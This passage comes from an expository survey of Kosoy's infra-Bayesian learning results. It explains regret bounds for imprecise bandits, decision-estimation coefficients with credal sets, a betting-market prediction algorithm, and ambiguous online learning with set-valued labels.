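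She also suggests reading the weights as a way of tolerating more regret under complex hypotheses, which should take longer to learn. This generally seems better than reading a weight as the probability that a hypothesis is true, since the hypotheses aren't always mutually exclusive. For example, a sequence of 0s satisfies both the hypothesis that all its bits are 0 and the hypothesis that its even-numbered bits are 0. Also, by the theorem on optimal policies, the exact weights don't affect what a patient agent eventually learns, as long as they are positive, though they do affect how much it loses while learning.

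### Bandits with imprecise outcomes

Bandit problems are a useful starting point for studying how fast an agent can learn, because the decisions in them have no lasting consequences. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) lets each hypothesis assign a credal set of outcome distributions to each arm. Once the agent has chosen an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and may use the whole history to do so. The agent observes the outcome and calculates its reward. The regret after N rounds is N times the best reward that any arm guarantees in one round, minus the agent's worst-case expected total reward.

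One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Standard stochastic bandit methods don't apply, because they work only if each setting has a fixed expected reward. Standard adversarial methods allow rewards to change from day to day, but with infinitely many settings they work only if the reward depends on the setting in a regular way. That condition can fail here, because drivers may switch destinations abruptly once a red light gets too long.

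In another of her examples, the agent has to learn where to set a dial. After each turn of the dial, one of three outcomes occurs. The third pays 1 and the others pay 0. At one position, the third outcome has a probability of exactly 1/3, so the expected payoff is 1/3 however the other two outcomes share the remaining probability. At a position 90 degrees away, the first two outcomes are equally likely, but the third may have any probability from 0 to 1, so no payoff is guaranteed. The agent doesn't know how the dial has been rotated, so it has to use the outcomes it sees to find the position that guarantees 1/3.

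Kosoy's algorithm chooses optimistically among hypotheses but evaluates each one by its worst case. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, selects the one with the highest guaranteed expected reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. As long as the true hypothesis is still in the set, the selected hypothesis guarantees at least as much as the true one. If the agent's average reward reaches that guarantee, the agent has no regret. If it falls short, the average outcome must conflict with the selected hypothesis, and after enough rounds the agent can discard that hypothesis along with others that made similar predictions.

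The regret is at most of order

R·S⁻¹·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√N,

up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow as a power of N. D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. R measures how large the hypotheses' parameters are, and S how steeply the credal sets meet the boundary of the outcome space. The average regret per round therefore falls roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The regret grows only logarithmically if there is a positive gap, which means roughly that whenever a hypothesis would mislead the agent about the best arm, its predictions for that arm differ from the true ones by at least a fixed amount.

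Kosoy also proved that the dependence on R and S is partly unavoidable. In one family of two-dimensional problems, the regret of every algorithm grows in proportion to N if R is as large as N^(3/2). The best achievable regret may grow more slowly with the dimension D than her bound does. Her general theorem gives a bound of order D²√N, but the best known algorithms for ordinary linear bandits, a special case, have regret of order D√N.

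The main restriction is that the credal sets must come from linear equations. For example, a hypothesis may fix the expected number of trips, but it may not just require that number to be at least 1,000. Kosoy proved that some simple classes of inequalities are very hard to learn. In her example, the expected outcome is a point in a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. The agent picks a direction, and its reward is how far the outcome lies in that direction. Each hypothesis has its own direction v and requires the outcome to lie at least −1/2 along it. An agent that picks v is guaranteed −1/2, but a direction 60 degrees or more away from v guarantees only −1.

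Suppose the agent picks x and the adversary responds with the outcome −x. The agent then learns only that v is at least 60 degrees from x, which rules out the directions closer to x than that. The number of such regions needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with D, so ruling them all out takes a very long time. Kosoy's lower bound on the regret is of order N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). The exponent is 2/3 for D = 7 and 0.98 for D = 101, and it approaches 1 as D grows, so no single exponent below 1 can bound the regret in every dimension.

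### Prediction and decision together

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops the requirement of linear equations and allows any credal set. An action in its framework can also be a complete policy for a multi-step episode, so the results cover reinforcement learning in which the situation resets after each episode.

They adapt a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for hypotheses that assign a single distribution to each action. The idea is that a good agent should either do well or learn something. We can describe the coefficient as a game:

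1. Start with a prediction P that gives each action a distribution over observations. The agent chooses probabilities for its actions.
2. An opponent chooses a hypothesis M that is hard to distinguish from P. The expected squared distance between the prediction and the nearest distribution that M allows must be at most ε².
3. The agent's loss is the best reward that M guarantees minus the expected reward of its actions according to P.

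The coefficient is the agent's loss when both sides play as well as possible and P is the worst possible prediction. In the version that Appel and Kosoy use, the opponent may also choose a hypothesis farther away, for example at up to twice the permitted squared distance, but then only half of the loss counts. If the coefficient is small, any hypothesis under which the agent would do badly makes noticeably different predictions, so the agent will soon have evidence about it.

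The distance is 0 whenever P lies inside the credal set, which creates a problem that precise hypotheses don't have. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never conflicts with the hypothesis, but it is always too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore need two bounds on the predictions over T rounds, β for the total squared distance from a true hypothesis and α for the total overestimate of the reward. If both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

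2T·(the coefficient at ε = √(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

If the coefficient is cε for some constant c, for instance, the first term is 2c√(βT).

To get such predictions, the algorithm simulates a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction strays from it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting reliably, because it would eventually have more than the total, so both kinds of error must stay small. For n hypotheses, β is at most ln(2n/δ), however many rounds there are. With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 19.

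The coefficient also nearly determines which classes an agent can learn with regret of order T^q for some q below 1. An agent can do this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and sufficiently good predictions are possible, but no algorithm can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. The bounds determine the rate less precisely. For a coefficient proportional to √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) if we ignore the contribution of prediction error, while the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

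For the linear bandits of the 2024 thesis, the new bound reduces the factor D_Z² to D_Z. For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the new bound is of order √(H²S³AT), where T is now the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If we adjust for the two papers' different reward scales and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, this threshold is 40 million episodes, so the improvement is mainly theoretical.

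Beliefs stated as inequalities can sometimes be learned, as the reinforcement learning algorithm shows. Each of its hypotheses consists of a recommended action for each state and a lower bound on the expected sum of the immediate reward and a score for the next state. These hypotheses are learnable because there are finitely many states and actions, and the learning bound grows with both numbers.

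A more serious limitation is computation. The thesis doesn't address it, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is inefficient and that they don't know whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in the reinforcement learning case. Imprecise hypotheses were attractive partly because an agent with limited computing power can't use exact ones. These theorems show that such an agent would eventually have enough data, but not that it could do the calculations.

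### Predicting sets of labels

It is easier to see how imprecision hinders learning in a setting without probabilities. In Kosoy (2025), *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a hypothesis gives a set of allowed labels for each case. For example, physics limits where a car can be in the next second, but the driver chooses among the remaining positions. The learner also predicts a set, which is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. For the half-known sequence, the learner must predict {0} at even positions, while {0, 1} is always correct at odd ones.

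A learner can be overconfident or underconfident, and it may never find out that it was underconfident. Suppose one of 1,000 cases is special and always has the label 1, while every other case may have either label. The learner starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one for each case that could be special. If it predicts {0, 1} for the special case, it is underconfident, but the label 1 that it then sees doesn't reveal the mistake, because an ordinary case could have that label too. If it predicts {1} for an ordinary case, it is overconfident and may see a 0, but that rules out only one hypothesis. With enough rounds, an adversary can force 999 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis gives each case a single label, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses can always keep to 9 mistakes or fewer.

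Kosoy proves that, in this setting, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee in N rounds is either bounded by a constant, of order √N up to logarithmic factors, or proportional to N, depending on the hypothesis class. Only the first and last of these rates occur in ordinary online learning. The paper assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but this assumption is weaker than usual because a hypothesis may leave many labels undetermined.

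### Which beliefs learning requires

None of these bounds requires a general inframeasure. The 2024 thesis uses a special kind of credal set, the decision-estimation results use credal sets in general, and the work on labels uses sets without any probabilities. The measures in the agents' hypotheses always have total mass 1, with no constants attached.

Kosoy has written that it is unclear which infradistributions are needed. Her work on learning points towards credal sets defined by linear equations, a narrower class than credal sets in general. Her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses about the physical world give no special place to the agent's viewpoint, seems to work better with cohomogeneous infradistributions, whose constants make up for the missing mass. She thinks some synthesis may be possible.

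She has also doubted whether the guarantees require a good update rule, although the need for one was the original reason for going beyond credal sets. She considers good learning algorithms more important in practice. The algorithms in these papers support her view, because they change their estimates and lists of hypotheses as data arrive but never apply the raw update to a credal set. In the episodic case, the agent commits to a policy for the whole episode before the episode starts, so it has no need to reconsider partway through.

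An agent that has only one long life and replans along the way needs general inframeasures if it relies on raw updates instead of returning to its original beliefs each time. So far there are no comparable regret bounds for such agents.
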